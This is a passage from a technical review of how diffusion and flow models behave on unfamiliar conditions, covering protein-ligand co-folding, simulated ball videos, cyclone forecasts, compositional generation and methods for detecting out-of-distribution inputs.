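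The models usually found the right pocket, and for about nine in ten ligands they also predicted the pocket's shape well. But they failed to position unfamiliar ligands correctly inside familiar pockets. They did somewhat better on ligands with more than 100 close relatives in the training data, such as cofactors, which appear in many different proteins.

Physical plausibility, unlike accuracy, hardly changed with similarity. Among successful predictions, 67% of those in the less familiar half of the similarity scale passed checks on geometry and energy, compared with 72% in the more familiar half. These figures exclude unsuccessful predictions, so they do not measure how plausible a typical wrong answer is.

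The predictions can also be physically implausible. Across the four models, 23% of predictions put ligand atoms too close to the protein, and 16% gave the ligand a different handedness from the one specified in the input. A variant called Boltz-1x adds physics-inspired forces during sampling and removes most of these errors. Its success rate stayed the same, so better adherence did not improve fidelity.

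Škrinjar and colleagues compared AlphaFold 3 with methods that place the ligand without diffusion. On a subset of 727 complexes, a conventional docking program given the true protein structure did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes are not harder for physical reasons. But the true structure is unknown in practice, and when the program was given AlphaFold 3's predicted protein instead, its success also depended on similarity.

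The most revealing baseline copies the ligand's position from the closest training complex and adjusts it slightly. When success was judged by the ligand's position alone, this baseline came close to AlphaFold 3 on familiar complexes. Like the lookup table for robot grasps, it shows that retrieval could produce much of this performance, but it doesn't prove that AlphaFold 3 retrieves. The baseline also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers used the true answer to choose the closest training complex.

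More data has not yet changed the pattern. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 additional database entries but was no better than Boltz-1 at a given level of similarity. Drawing more samples did not solve the problem either. Even the best of 25 predictions per complex got worse as similarity fell, so the models often never generate the correct position.

Some results are more favourable. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested ligands unlike those in the training data on the enzyme Mac1. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 placed the ligand's centre within 2.5 ångströms of the correct position in 90% to 92% of 489 structures, against 80% for conventional docking. This is a looser criterion, because a ligand can have its centre in the right place and still point the wrong way. The test also used only one enzyme, so it gives little evidence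 about new pockets. PoseBench finds that co-folding generally beats docking but performs poorly on new binding poses.

### Balls at speeds never seen in training

Simulated physics removes some doubt that proteins leave about what a model has already seen. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video diffusion models from scratch on coloured balls that moved, collided or fell according to simple laws. This is a different team from the Kang and colleagues who studied regression networks that revert to a constant. The condition was the first three frames of a 32-frame video, which are enough to work out a ball's speed. The models generated the remaining frames, and the researchers compared the ball's speed in them with the simulator's.

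For a ball moving steadily at a familiar speed, the largest model in the main comparison had an average error of 0.012 after training on 3 million videos, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method alone produces. When the ball's speed or size was outside the training range, the error was 0.427.

The next table gives the error outside the training range for each model on each dataset. The values for the smallest and largest models come from a table in *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025).

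| Parameters | 30,000 videos | 300,000 videos | 3 million videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22.5 million | 0.435 | 0.293 | 0.288 |
| 89.5 million | 0.433 | 0.328 | 0.358 |
| 310 million | 0.378 | 0.385 | 0.427 |

More data reduced the smallest model's error, though it remained far above the error for familiar speeds. The largest model got worse with more data. Kang, Yue and colleagues regard the variation as random. They also trained a model with 456 million parameters on the largest dataset and saw no improvement.

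A larger training set did help with unseen combinations of objects. In a more complex simulator, each scene contained four of eight types of object, which allows 70 combinations. People judged 67% of the videos for unseen combinations to be physically abnormal when the model had trained on 6 combinations, but only 10% when it had trained on 60. The larger training set also contained ten times as many videos, but the wider range of combinations probably mattered more, since additional data alone did not fix the errors at unfamiliar speeds.

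### Reverting to familiar motion

Kang, Yue and colleagues trained a model only on videos of slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4.0). When the opening frames showed a ball moving at a speed in between, the generated ball tended to slow down or speed up until it resembled the training videos. When the gap between the training speeds was narrower, the model interpolated correctly in most cases.

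The result for the wide gap is closer to the mixture model than to a simple blend of velocity fields. Averaging a slow video and a fast one would show two faint balls in different places, but the models generated one solid ball at a roughly familiar speed. Self-guidance might still describe what happens across narrow gaps, where neighbouring videos overlap.

Surrounding data also mattered for predicting collisions. The researchers left square holes in the training grid of starting speeds for the two balls. Errors stayed small inside a hole surrounded by training data but became large outside the trained region.

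A further experiment trained models on speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 and tested them on slower balls. The generated balls sped up towards the trained range. When the training data also included mirrored videos, with balls moving the other way, a slow ball occasionally reversed direction just after the opening frames. Kang, Yue and colleagues suggest that the model treated a mirrored training video as the closest match to the slow ball. But a ball moving forwards at 1.0 is closer in velocity to one moving forwards at 2.5 than to one moving backwards at 2.5. The occasional reversals fit a random choice among several similar training videos better than a strict search for the nearest one.

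The models can also contradict what the condition plainly shows. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model that received opening frames of a blue ball turned it into a square in the frames that followed. In all 1,400 tests of this kind, the shape changed to match the colour. In similar tests, colour took priority over size, size over speed, and speed over shape. These errors are misreadings of the condition rather than marginal sampling, because a model that ignored its condition could not keep the colour so reliably.

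Kang, Yue and colleagues tested only diffusion models. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* adds Galileo to the comparison, an older system that combines a neural network with a physics engine. On steady motion, Galileo's error was 0.018 within the training range and 0.019 outside it. On collisions, it was less accurate than the diffusion models at familiar speeds (0.050 against 0.015 to 0.030) but much more accurate at unfamiliar ones (0.054 against 0.15 to 0.27). Galileo can extrapolate because its designers supplied the laws of motion. Its results therefore show that the task can be solved from the available information, but they don't show how well a regression network would do.

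Later work suggests that a video model can represent motion that it fails to reproduce. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) examined three video diffusion models on the falling-ball videos from this simulator. A linear regression on their internal activations recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly and explained 88% to 99% of the variation in its starting speed. Two non-diffusion video networks did about as well. The study did not include the models that failed on unfamiliar speeds, so it can't establish where their failure arises. If their activations also encode the speed, the fault would lie in how the denoiser uses it.

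Newer video models still make basic mistakes. In one example from *Principia* (2026), a set of physics tests, blocks slide plausibly under friction, with timing that correctly does not depend on their mass. In others, blocks deform or move wrongly after a collision. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that video models capture regularities that correlate with physics but do not enforce its laws. Neither paper shows how far the scenes were from the training data, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions than the controlled simulations.

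### Storms that come out too weak

The deterministic counterexample is FourCastNet, a weather forecasting model that missed a Category 5 storm after training without strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues (2025) designed that test to imitate a "gray swan", which *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* defines as an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

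The equivalent test for diffusion would be to retrain a model such as GenCast, a conditional diffusion model for weather forecasting, without strong storms. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) ran an easier test. They left the training data unchanged, so strong cyclones were rare but present, and evaluated forecasts for 178 cyclones from later years.

They compared GenCast with FourCastNet 3 and FGN, which also produce many possible forecasts but generate each step in a single pass. Both were trained on the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the spread of a set of forecasts with the value that occurred.

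On 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and medium range. FourCastNet 3 had a smaller average bias for about the first six days, after which the two were similar. However, GenCast's forecasts of the area around the cyclone were 3% to 5% better overall than FourCastNet 3's. On 53 storms from 2025, a later version of GenCast and FGN underestimated the winds by similar amounts, while the physics-based ensemble from the European weather centre ECMWF stayed within 10% of the reference.

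The training data may explain much of this. All three models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that makes cyclone winds too weak. GenCast and FGN were later trained further on sharper data, but their storms stayed about as strong as ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove that the training data is the cause.

The weak storms are otherwise realistic. Stronger winds normally go with lower central pressure, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.84 in GenCast and −0.83 in FGN, against −0.88 in the reference data. FGN, which does not use diffusion, matched GenCast here even though its training loss is computed separately for each variable at each location. Both kinds of model can therefore produce a coherent storm of the wrong strength.

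Other non-diffusion models have related weaknesses. Pangu-Weather predicts most cyclone tracks better than physics-based models do, but *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that it falls short on rare tracks with a sudden turn. The weakness in predicting intensity is avoidable. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that also trained on a dedicated cyclone database and predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. As with disordered proteins, better training targets helped a lot. Neither remedy shows whether a model can predict a storm stronger than any in its training data.

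### Which failures belong to diffusion?

Invented protein structure is the strongest candidate for a failure specific to diffusion, because it appeared with the switch to diffusion and looks like what a sampler should produce when its conditioning input doesn't determine the answer. But the cause may be broader, since any generative model that produces sharp samples could invent structure in the same way, whether or not it removes noise step by step.

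Models without diffusion also predict storms that are too weak and lose accuracy on proteins with few known relatives. Abramson and colleagues found that accuracy depends on the number of related sequences in very similar ways for AlphaFold 3 and AlphaFold-Multimer v2.3, though only AlphaFold 3 has a diffusion module.

To test whether diffusion causes the results for altered binding sites and unfamiliar speeds, researchers would need to compare each diffusion model with a regression model that has the same encoder and training data. In the video experiment, the regression model might predict a blurred ball moving at a speed between the two trained speeds, as an average would. If it instead predicted a sharp ball moving at one of the trained speeds, the reversion to familiar motion would come from how networks generalise rather than from diffusion.

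## Can they extrapolate to new combinations and target values?

Diffusion models can often combine familiar attributes in new ways if each attribute affects its own part of the output. They usually fail when a requested value is more than slightly outside the training range. In both cases, the correct output may lie outside the training data.

Suppose a model trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels is asked for a radius of 30. The nearest training output, a circle of radius 20, would fit the training data perfectly but be the wrong size. If a model trained on red triangles and blue circles is asked for a blue triangle, its training data is more relevant because it includes both the color and the shape. But the model still has to combine them in a way that no training example does.

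### Multiplying distributions

Soiffer and colleagues study cases like the two drugs in the earlier laboratory example, where the right answer follows from the training distributions. Suppose the outcome has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and x₁ influences x₂. Drug 1 changes only x₁, and drug 2 changes only how x₂ responds to x₁. Let P₀ be the distribution for untreated cells, and P₁ and P₂ the distributions for each drug alone. If the drugs don't interfere with each other, then together they give

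P₁₂(x) ∝ P₁(x) · P₂(x) / P₀(x)

P₁ and P₂ each contain some untreated behaviour, and dividing by P₀ removes it. The general version raises each distribution Pₐ to a power wₐ, which may be negative, and multiplies them together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the score of the combination is the weighted sum of the individual scores, Σ wₐSₐ. For P₁P₂/P₀, the weights are 1, 1 and −1.

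This suggests a simple sampler that denoises as usual but uses the weighted sum of the learned scores at every noise level. Guidance works this way, and self-guidance would make a network do much the same even if the sampler didn't explicitly combine the scores.

Soiffer and colleagues bound the sampler's total error by the sum of two errors. Sampling error is the distance between the samples and the exact product of the learned distributions. Score-estimation error is the distance between that product and the product of the true distributions.

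### Why adding scores can give the wrong spread

As in self-guidance, the weighted sum is generally wrong for noisy data, because the order of adding noise and combining matters. Soiffer and colleagues calculate the effect for normal distributions centred on zero. In one dimension, with variances vₐ, their Theorem 1 gives the correct variance of the combination:

v = 1 / Σ (wₐ/vₐ)

The combination exists only if the sum is positive. By Theorem 2, when the simple sampler adds no fresh noise and the weights add up to 1, the variance it produces is the product of the individual variances, each raised to the power of its weight.

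If two distributions have variances of 0.1 and 10 and weights of ½ each, the correct variance is 1/(5 + 0.05) = 0.198, but the sampler gives √(0.1 × 10) = 1, about five times the correct value. With variances of 0.01 and 100, it gives fifty times the correct value. The calculation assumes perfect scores, so better training would not fix this error.

Theorem 2 also gives the standard deviation of 10 in the earlier self-guidance example, where the variances were 0.01 and 1 and the weights were −1 and 2. The sum in Theorem 1 is then −100 + 2 = −98. Because this is negative, the product these weights describe is not a distribution, but the sampler still returns ordinary-looking numbers.

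*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that sampling error disappears if each condition changes its own coordinates of the output and those coordinates are independent of the rest. Diffusion adds noise to each coordinate separately, which preserves their independence, so the order of adding noise and combining doesn't matter. The same holds if the coordinates separate only after a rotation of the space.

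### When correction makes things worse

Feynman–Kac correction, which Skreta and colleagues proposed in 2025, aims to remove the sampling error. It runs K samples, called particles, side by side. At each step it estimates how far the simple sampler is departing from the intended product, then copies some particles and drops others to compensate. If the weights add up to 1, a particle's log weight changes at a rate of

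g = (η²/2) · (Σ wₐ‖Sₐ‖² − ‖Σ wₐSₐ‖²)

where η sets how much fresh noise the sampler adds. Soiffer and colleagues prove that g is zero everywhere when each drug affects its own independent coordinates, since there is no sampling error to correct. With learned scores, the terms don't cancel exactly. What remains is estimation error, and the correction then copies particles on the basis of that error.

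They tested this in two dimensions. Drug 1 gives a variance of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and drug 2 does the reverse. If untreated cells have a variance of 10 along both axes, the correct combination has a variance of 1 along both, well inside the training data. If untreated cells have a variance of 1, the combination has a variance of 10 along both axes, so its typical samples are far out in both directions at once, where training data are scarce. Changing the untreated variance from 10 to 20, or from 1 to 1.1, gives versions in which the drugs' effects don't separate.

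The table shows the distance between the samples and the correct distribution, averaged over 30 training runs with 10,000 training samples each.

| Correct combination | Effects separate? | Learned scores: uncorrected → 256 particles | Exact scores: uncorrected → 256 particles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the data | Yes | 0.075 → 0.078 | 0.035 → 0.035 |
| Inside the data | No | 0.096 → 0.079 | 0.066 → 0.033 |
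| Outside the data | Yes | 0.39 → 2.82 | 0.11 → 0.11 |
| Outside the data | No | 0.85 → 2.83 | 0.64 → 0.08 |

For comparison, placing every sample at zero would give about 3.2 in the third row and 2.3 in the fourth. The corrected samples in the fourth row were therefore further from the right answer than if they had all been zero. The correction worked well with exact scores, so the network's estimates of those scores caused the poor result.

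Soiffer and colleagues conclude that estimation error often dominates outside the data. Their results clearly support this with the correction, but are mixed without it, because in the fourth row even exact scores leave a distance of 0.64, most of the 0.85 left by learned scores.

The correction can also help. In a test with mixtures of normal distributions, where the target also lay outside the data, using 16 particles reduced the distance from 3.96 to 2.17. Using 256 particles reduced it less, to 2.67.

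A more realistic test used generated photographs of rooms. It tried to combine "room with a couch" and "room with a painting", which occupy different parts of the picture, or "room with a couch" and "room with a coffee table", which need the same floor space. When the training data contained many rooms with both objects, the correction helped both appear. When such rooms were rare, couches and paintings only sometimes appeared together, and the correction mostly added distortion. Couches and coffee tables never appeared together. These results are illustrative samples without success rates. Under 2% of the untreated, mostly empty rooms contained both objects, so the combination was rare in training but not absent.

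Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in some realistic settings no sampling-time method can efficiently generate the right combination. They haven't proved this. Their theorems assume exact scores, and their experiments cover only one correction method. The conjecture is limited to "vanilla" models, which train with the standard loss and have no design features for handling combinations. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports success with a different sampling-time method, which finds recurring patterns in a pretrained model and combines them. The tests used new combinations of known factors, so the result is evidence against a broad reading of the conjecture, but perhaps not against a narrower one limited to cases where the scores are unreliable.

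### Giving the network a new combination directly

The experiments above add the scores for familiar conditions. A user would more often give the network the new combination as a single condition.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* with shapes that were circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small. They trained a network on four of the eight combinations: a starting one and three that each changed a single attribute. The network learned to generate the other four. The three that were one change away from the training set appeared around the 20th pass through the data, and the one that was two changes away appeared around the 40th.

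That last ability appeared suddenly. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the way success rates multiply, since an image counts as correct only if every attribute is right. If each of three attributes is right 80% of the time, all three are right only 51% of the time. In their experiment, colour was the last attribute the model learned to get right, which delayed correct combinations.

The results depended heavily on which combinations were in the training data. In a harder version, one element of the condition changed only in examples that were also small blue triangles. The network associated that element with small triangles and drew them where small circles were correct, much as the video models described earlier turned blue balls into squares. Fine-tuning on one of the missing combinations did not fix the others, and fine-tuning on the failed combinations made the network forget what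 it had learned before.

Ordinary conditioning can fail even when the network is able to produce what was requested. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and Lee (2024) found that interventions inside a network trained on synthetic data could change an attribute earlier in training than ordinary conditioning could.

### New images made of familiar parts

Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained models on pictures of one to three objects, with the condition giving the objects' locations, and tested whether the models could place more than three. The models shared the same architecture and training images and differed only in the format of the condition. The table gives the largest number of objects at which each model still succeeded some of the time.

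| Format of the condition | Standard network | Network restricted to local dependence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid marking every object | 7 | Not tested |
| Grid marking one object chosen at random | 2 | 9 |
| List of coordinates | 3 | 9 |

Bradley attributes the successful model's performance to local conditional scores, meaning that the score at each pixel depends only on certain other pixels, usually nearby ones, and on the conditions relevant to them. Bradley proves that scores have a particular structure of this kind exactly when the picture divides into independent regions, each controlled by one condition. Measurements agreed with the theory. At high noise, the model that reached seven objects responded locally to the condition, and the failing models did not. The right-hand column shows stronger evidence, which is that building locality into the failing models repaired them.

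A picture with seven objects is unlike any training picture, but each small region of it looks like a region the model has seen. If seven objects is the correct output, the picture would score poorly on adherence to the training data when measured as a whole, but well when measured region by region.

Locality would also help in the third row of Soiffer and colleagues' table. Drug 1 affects only the first axis, so along the second axis its score equals the untreated score, and the two should cancel in the sum. A network with local conditional scores would compute them identically, so they would cancel however far out the sample was. An ordinary network can make different errors in each, and the difference stays in the sum. Consistent with this, the uncorrected distance in that row rose from 0.39 to 0.76 when Soiffer and colleagues trained a separate network for each condition, so that nothing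 in training pushed their errors to match.

It is less clear whether locality explains how large image generators behave. In SDXL, a text-to-image model, Bradley found that each word of a prompt had nearly the same influence at every location, and the model rarely put a horse, a dog and a cat in the positions given in the prompt. The network's internal features moderately separated categories such as animals and art styles. Bradley calls this evidence suggestive.

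Composition therefore works best when each attribute controls its own part of the output, or of an internal representation, and the network keeps those parts separate. The training data also need to vary the attributes independently. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found that models did better when trained on many combinations with few images of each than on few combinations with many images of each. The training objective may matter too. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports that models trained to learn a continuous distribution, as diffusion models are, combine attributes better than models trained to predict discrete categories.

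### Values outside the training range

Sethi and colleagues also tested single attributes, using simple shapes on a 64 × 64 pixel canvas. They conditioned directly on the attribute's numeric value, such as the radius of a circle, so no image or text encoder could introduce errors. Accuracy was 100% at every training value.

| Attribute | Training values | Test values | Accuracy on test values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
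| Radius | 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 51.5% |
| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre along each axis | At least 4 pixels further out | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | The remaining angles | 68.0% |
| Number of objects | 2 to 7 | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | 52.5% |

The models drew circles reliably up to a radius of 24 and failed from 27. Even when they failed, the circles were usually closer to the requested size than the nearest training size was, so the models went part of the way towards the new value, unlike the video models whose balls drifted back to speeds seen in training. Requests for distant positions sometimes produced several circles or broken shapes, so those outputs lost adherence as well as fidelity.

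The rotation average hides large differences between training runs. Of ten networks that differed only in their random seed, four were accurate at every missing angle, three had middling errors, and three were off by more than 30° on average. All ten fitted the training angles equally well, which directly demonstrates the earlier point that the training loss does not determine the response to unfamiliar conditions. Rotation is also an easier test than it looks, because angles wrap around and the missing range therefore has training data on both sides.

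How the number enters the network strongly affected accuracy on new radii. Replacing the default linear layer with a sinusoidal code, a standard way of turning numbers into wave-like features, cut accuracy from 51.5% to 7.1%. A model that always drew the nearest training circle would also score 7.1%. It would pass at one of the 14 test radii, because a circle of radius 20 overlaps one of radius 21 by just over the required 90%. The sinusoidal network may therefore have been drawing the nearest training size, though the score alone can't confirm it.

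Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not clearly improve extrapolation for any of the four attributes. Flow matching averaged lower than the default diffusion objective on all four. A U-Net of similar size did better than the default transformer on the number of objects (79.6%) but much worse on rotation (11.2%).

### Asking for a higher reward than the data contain

Designers of molecules and proteins often want something better than any existing example. One approach is to train a diffusion model conditioned on a measured property, called the reward, and then request a high value when sampling. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) analyse the limits of this approach in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*.

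In the main theorem, the data lie on a flat surface with d dimensions inside a larger space. The reward rises steadily in one direction along the surface and is reduced for outputs off the surface. In protein design, for example, the surface might represent stable molecules. Moving beyond the training examples along the surface, in the direction of rising reward, brings the output closer to the target, but leaving the surface makes it worse.

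If the user asks for a reward of a, the shortfall is bounded by three terms:

a − average reward of the samples ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃

E₁ comes from errors in the reward model, which Yuan and colleagues train on a small labelled dataset and then use to label the rest of the data. E₂ is the diffusion model's error along the surface, and E₃ is the average penalty for leaving it.

In a special case analyzed by Yuan and colleagues, the bound on E₂ grows in proportion to the target a when a is below d, and in proportion to a² when a is above d. The bound shrinks with the amount of data n only as n^(−1/6). Above d, doubling the target therefore quadruples the bound, and reversing that increase would take 4⁶, or 4,096, times as much data. The theorem assumes normally distributed data, so a high target is extremely rare in training but never impossible.

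The theory limits E₃ partly through the network's design. Yuan and colleagues assume a denoiser whose clean estimates always lie on a learned surface, so an unfamiliar target can't move them off it. Their simulation used an ordinary U-Net instead. The average reward followed the target at first, then fell as the target rose further and the samples moved off the surface.

They saw a related problem when they used a reward network's gradient to steer Stable Diffusion towards high-scoring images, instead of feeding the target to the denoiser. Higher targets kept raising the predicted reward, but the gap between the predicted and true reward widened, and the images became more colourful and worse in quality. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024), a later analysis, removes the need for a separate reward model, but its bound still depends on how far the target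 distribution is from the training data.

Guo, Shen and colleagues (*Reward Transport*, 2026) tested a flow model for molecules well outside its training range. During training, they sorted random noise vectors by a measure of their size and molecules by a chemical property, then paired the two lists in order. The network also receives this noise measure as a control signal s, in standard deviations from its mean. A signal of 3 corresponds to roughly the top 0.13% of training molecules, and 7 is far beyond any value the network would have received in training.

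| Control signal s | Average logP | Average QED |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.30 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 0.452 |
| 5 | 4.43 | 0.477 |
| 7 | 5.44 | 0.477 |

LogP, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, kept rising at a steady rate, and the molecules grew from 14 to 23 heavy atoms on average. QED, a score for how drug-like a molecule is, stopped improving after s = 5. The signal raised QED from a low starting point, but even the highest average QED was well below the training set's 0.73.

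Every generated molecule was chemically valid, but this is weak evidence that the outputs stayed close to the training data. Guo and colleagues represent molecules in SELFIES, a notation designed so that any sequence of symbols decodes to a valid molecule.

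## Can unfamiliar inputs be detected or handled safely?

Some methods detect unfamiliar inputs well on particular tasks, but none works on every task. The most direct approach trains a flow model so that its sampling paths curve noticeably when the condition is invalid. This worked well in small experiments, but the results depended heavily on which invalid examples were used in training. Monitors based on features can miss an unfamiliar input if the encoder maps it to familiar features, and many also raise frequent false alarms.

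### Why the output gives no warning

A plausible output doesn't show that the input was familiar. The cup-grasping policy made ordinary grasps in front of a picture of a cat.

The spread among samples isn't a reliable sign either, because it measures how varied the outputs are, not how much the model learned about the condition. In the earlier two-output example, the smoothest model returns 3 every time at the unfamiliar condition c = 2, so its spread is zero. An accurate model can have a wide spread at a familiar condition, such as when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. *Zero-Shot Uncertainty Quantification using Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) points out that users have to test on out-of-distribution data to learn whether the true output is close to the average of the samples.

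Likelihood can also be a misleading test for unfamiliar conditions. A conditional model learns p(x | c), the probability of an output given the condition, but not p(c), the probability of the condition, so it can give its own output a high likelihood even when the condition is unfamiliar. Narrow distributions also have higher peak densities than wide ones. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a peak density of about 4, compared with 0.4 for a standard deviation of 1, so a model's output can score higher under a narrow but wrong distribution than under one that is appropriately wide. Training a second generative model on the conditions doesn't necessarily help, because such models often give high likelihoods to simple inputs unlike their training data.

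### Training the paths to bend

The ordinary training loss does not constrain the velocity field at unfamiliar conditions. Tsakonas and colleagues use this freedom in a method called Diverging Flows, which makes the model fail recognisably on such conditions. They argue that without this method, the model's smoothness makes the paths for invalid conditions look normal.

Each training step starts like ordinary flow matching, with a point on the line from noise z to a training output x, and the direction u = x − z as the target. The method then finds a nearby invalid condition c̃, called a negative, and computes the velocity v at the same point under both conditions. Two extra losses compare the results:

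L_repel = max(0, ‖u − v(c)‖ − ‖u − v(c̃)‖ + m_r)

L_curve = max(0, d(u, v(c)) − d(u, v(c̃)) + m_c)

The repulsion loss reaches zero once the velocity error at c̃ exceeds the error at c by the margin m_r. If the error is 0.5 at c̃ and 0.2 at c, and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.7. The curvature loss does the same for direction, using d, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The value of d is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Once either loss reaches zero, it no longer changes the model, which keeps the velocities from growing without limit. The total loss is a weighted sum of these two losses and the ordinary flow-matching loss.

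Negatives must be close to valid conditions, because distant ones are too easy. Tsakonas and colleagues usually find them with projected gradient descent (PGD), a technique from adversarial attack research. Starting at a valid condition c, PGD moves every number in the condition a small step in the direction that increases the flow-matching error, and repeats this a few times. No number may change by more than ε in total, typically 0.1 for inputs that range from −1 to 1.

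At run time, the model generates an output as usual, and the straightness score described earlier is used as the detection score. This score is the path's distance from the straight line, averaged over the output's dimensions and summed over the sampling steps. Calculating it takes about 0.8% more computation.

To set the alarm threshold, the method scores a set of valid conditions held out from training. With 999 of them and a false-alarm target of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. On average, at most 5% of new valid conditions will trigger an alarm if they come from the same distribution as the held-out set. The guarantee does not limit how many invalid conditions go undetected.

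Tsakonas and colleagues also prove that a path must bend or change speed if its velocity deviates enough from the straight line between its ends. But the losses use a different line, the one to the training output. If the velocity at invalid conditions were one large constant everywhere, for example, the repulsion loss would be zero, yet every path would be straight and score zero. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether trained networks bend their paths.

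### Detection results

The experiments include the two spiral tasks described earlier and a model that forecasts surface temperature six hours ahead. For the temperature model, the invalid conditions are real temperature maps with an artificial hot spot in a historically cold region. Another model turns handwritten digits into colour images of house numbers, and its invalid conditions are pictures of clothing or handwritten Japanese characters. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

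| Task | Standard model, likelihood | Standard model, path score | Three-model ensemble | Diverging Flows with PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generating points on a spiral | 0.493 | 0.495 | Not tested | 0.981 |
| Predicting the next points on a spiral | 0.566 | 0.594 | 0.688 | 0.998 |
| Forecasting temperature | 0.512 | 0.599 | 0.863 | 0.991 |
| House numbers, given clothing | 0.529 | 0.527 | Not tested | 0.955 |
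| House numbers, given Japanese characters | 0.516 | 0.513 | Not tested | 0.860 |

The path score detects few invalid conditions on a standard model, so the improvement comes from the new losses. With a false-alarm target of 5%, the score missed 98% and 94.5% of invalid conditions on the two spiral tasks with the standard model, compared with 4.6% and 1.0% with Diverging Flows. With Diverging Flows, it also missed 1.6% of the maps with hot spots.

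The new losses hardly affected accuracy on valid conditions. The average squared error of the temperature forecasts rose from 0.00081 to 0.00082, less than the variation between training runs, and the FID of the house numbers went from 4.102 to 4.104. Training takes more compute, because each step of the PGD search requires another forward and backward pass through the network, but on the spiral, one search step worked almost as well as five.

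A model trained on nearby negatives might still fail to detect distant conditions. To check this, Tsakonas and colleagues gave the temperature model digits, clothing and random noise, and the AUROC was 1.000 for each. They report no score for the standard model on these inputs, so the new losses may not fully explain the result.

A separate detector can do as well as Diverging Flows. DiffPath fits a second diffusion model to valid inputs and examines its paths. It scored 0.993 on temperature, and 0.991 and 0.929 on the two house-number tests. Diverging Flows has the advantage of needing only one model.

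### How much depends on the negatives

Other sources of negatives gave very different results.

| Source of negatives | Temperature | Clothing | Japanese characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.860 |
| Image distortions, such as shearing and erasing blocks | 0.733 | 0.987 | 0.892 |
| Masking parts of the input | 0.729 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| A separate set of handwritten characters | Not tested | 0.710 | 0.572 |

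Distortions worked better than PGD on digits, where it is easy to tell what makes an image invalid, but a distorted temperature map may still be valid. On the spiral prediction task, random negatives reduced the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.662.

PGD has its own settings to tune. With ε = 0.01, detection fell to chance on the spiral generation task because the negatives overlapped with valid data. With ε = 0.8, the AUROC on temperature was 0.640. The repulsion margin had to be about 100 times larger for temperature than for the spiral.

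An engineer can't discover a bad setting from valid data alone, because even a useless detector meets its false-alarm target after calibration. Testing on known anomalies would reveal the problem, but later anomalies may not resemble them.

### Distance between features

A simpler detector measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. ALT, the lookup table that He and colleagues built, measures this distance with cosine similarity and bases its warnings on it.

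ALT's warnings depend heavily on the threshold. The earlier results, with warnings in two of the seven distractor tests, used a threshold of 0.75. At 0.9, still using only images, ALT flagged all seven, so it would often have stopped the robot unnecessarily. The two warnings at 0.75 also didn't coincide with Diffusion Policy's two errors. ALT has its own encoder, and an input that is unusual for one encoder may not cause problems for a policy that uses another.

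Feature distance also fails if the encoder maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls feature collapse. No score computed from the features alone can then separate the two inputs. Diverging Flows would also fail if a fixed encoder gave both inputs the same features, because identical features produce identical paths. In the temperature and digit experiments, PGD altered the raw input and the encoder was trained with the rest of the model, so the encoder may have learned to give altered inputs different features.

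*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) recommends encoders that preserve distances, so that inputs far apart have features far apart. Common ways to encourage this are to penalize the network's gradients and limit its weight matrices. But *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) cites extensive experiments in which feature density alone was not enough to tell whether a prediction was correct.

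### Unfamiliar inputs that cause no failure

A robot can often handle unfamiliar inputs, so a monitor that detects them may raise many false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compared several monitors on five tasks, with changes such as different block sizes. A monitor that measured the distance to the nearest cluster of familiar features raised an alarm in 76% of successful runs.

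The FIPER monitor requires two warning signs before raising an alarm. The first is high error from a network trained to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on features from successful runs. This error rises when the features are new. The second is high entropy among sampled actions. Entropy is more useful here than variance because actions split between two clear options, such as left and right, have high variance but fairly low entropy.

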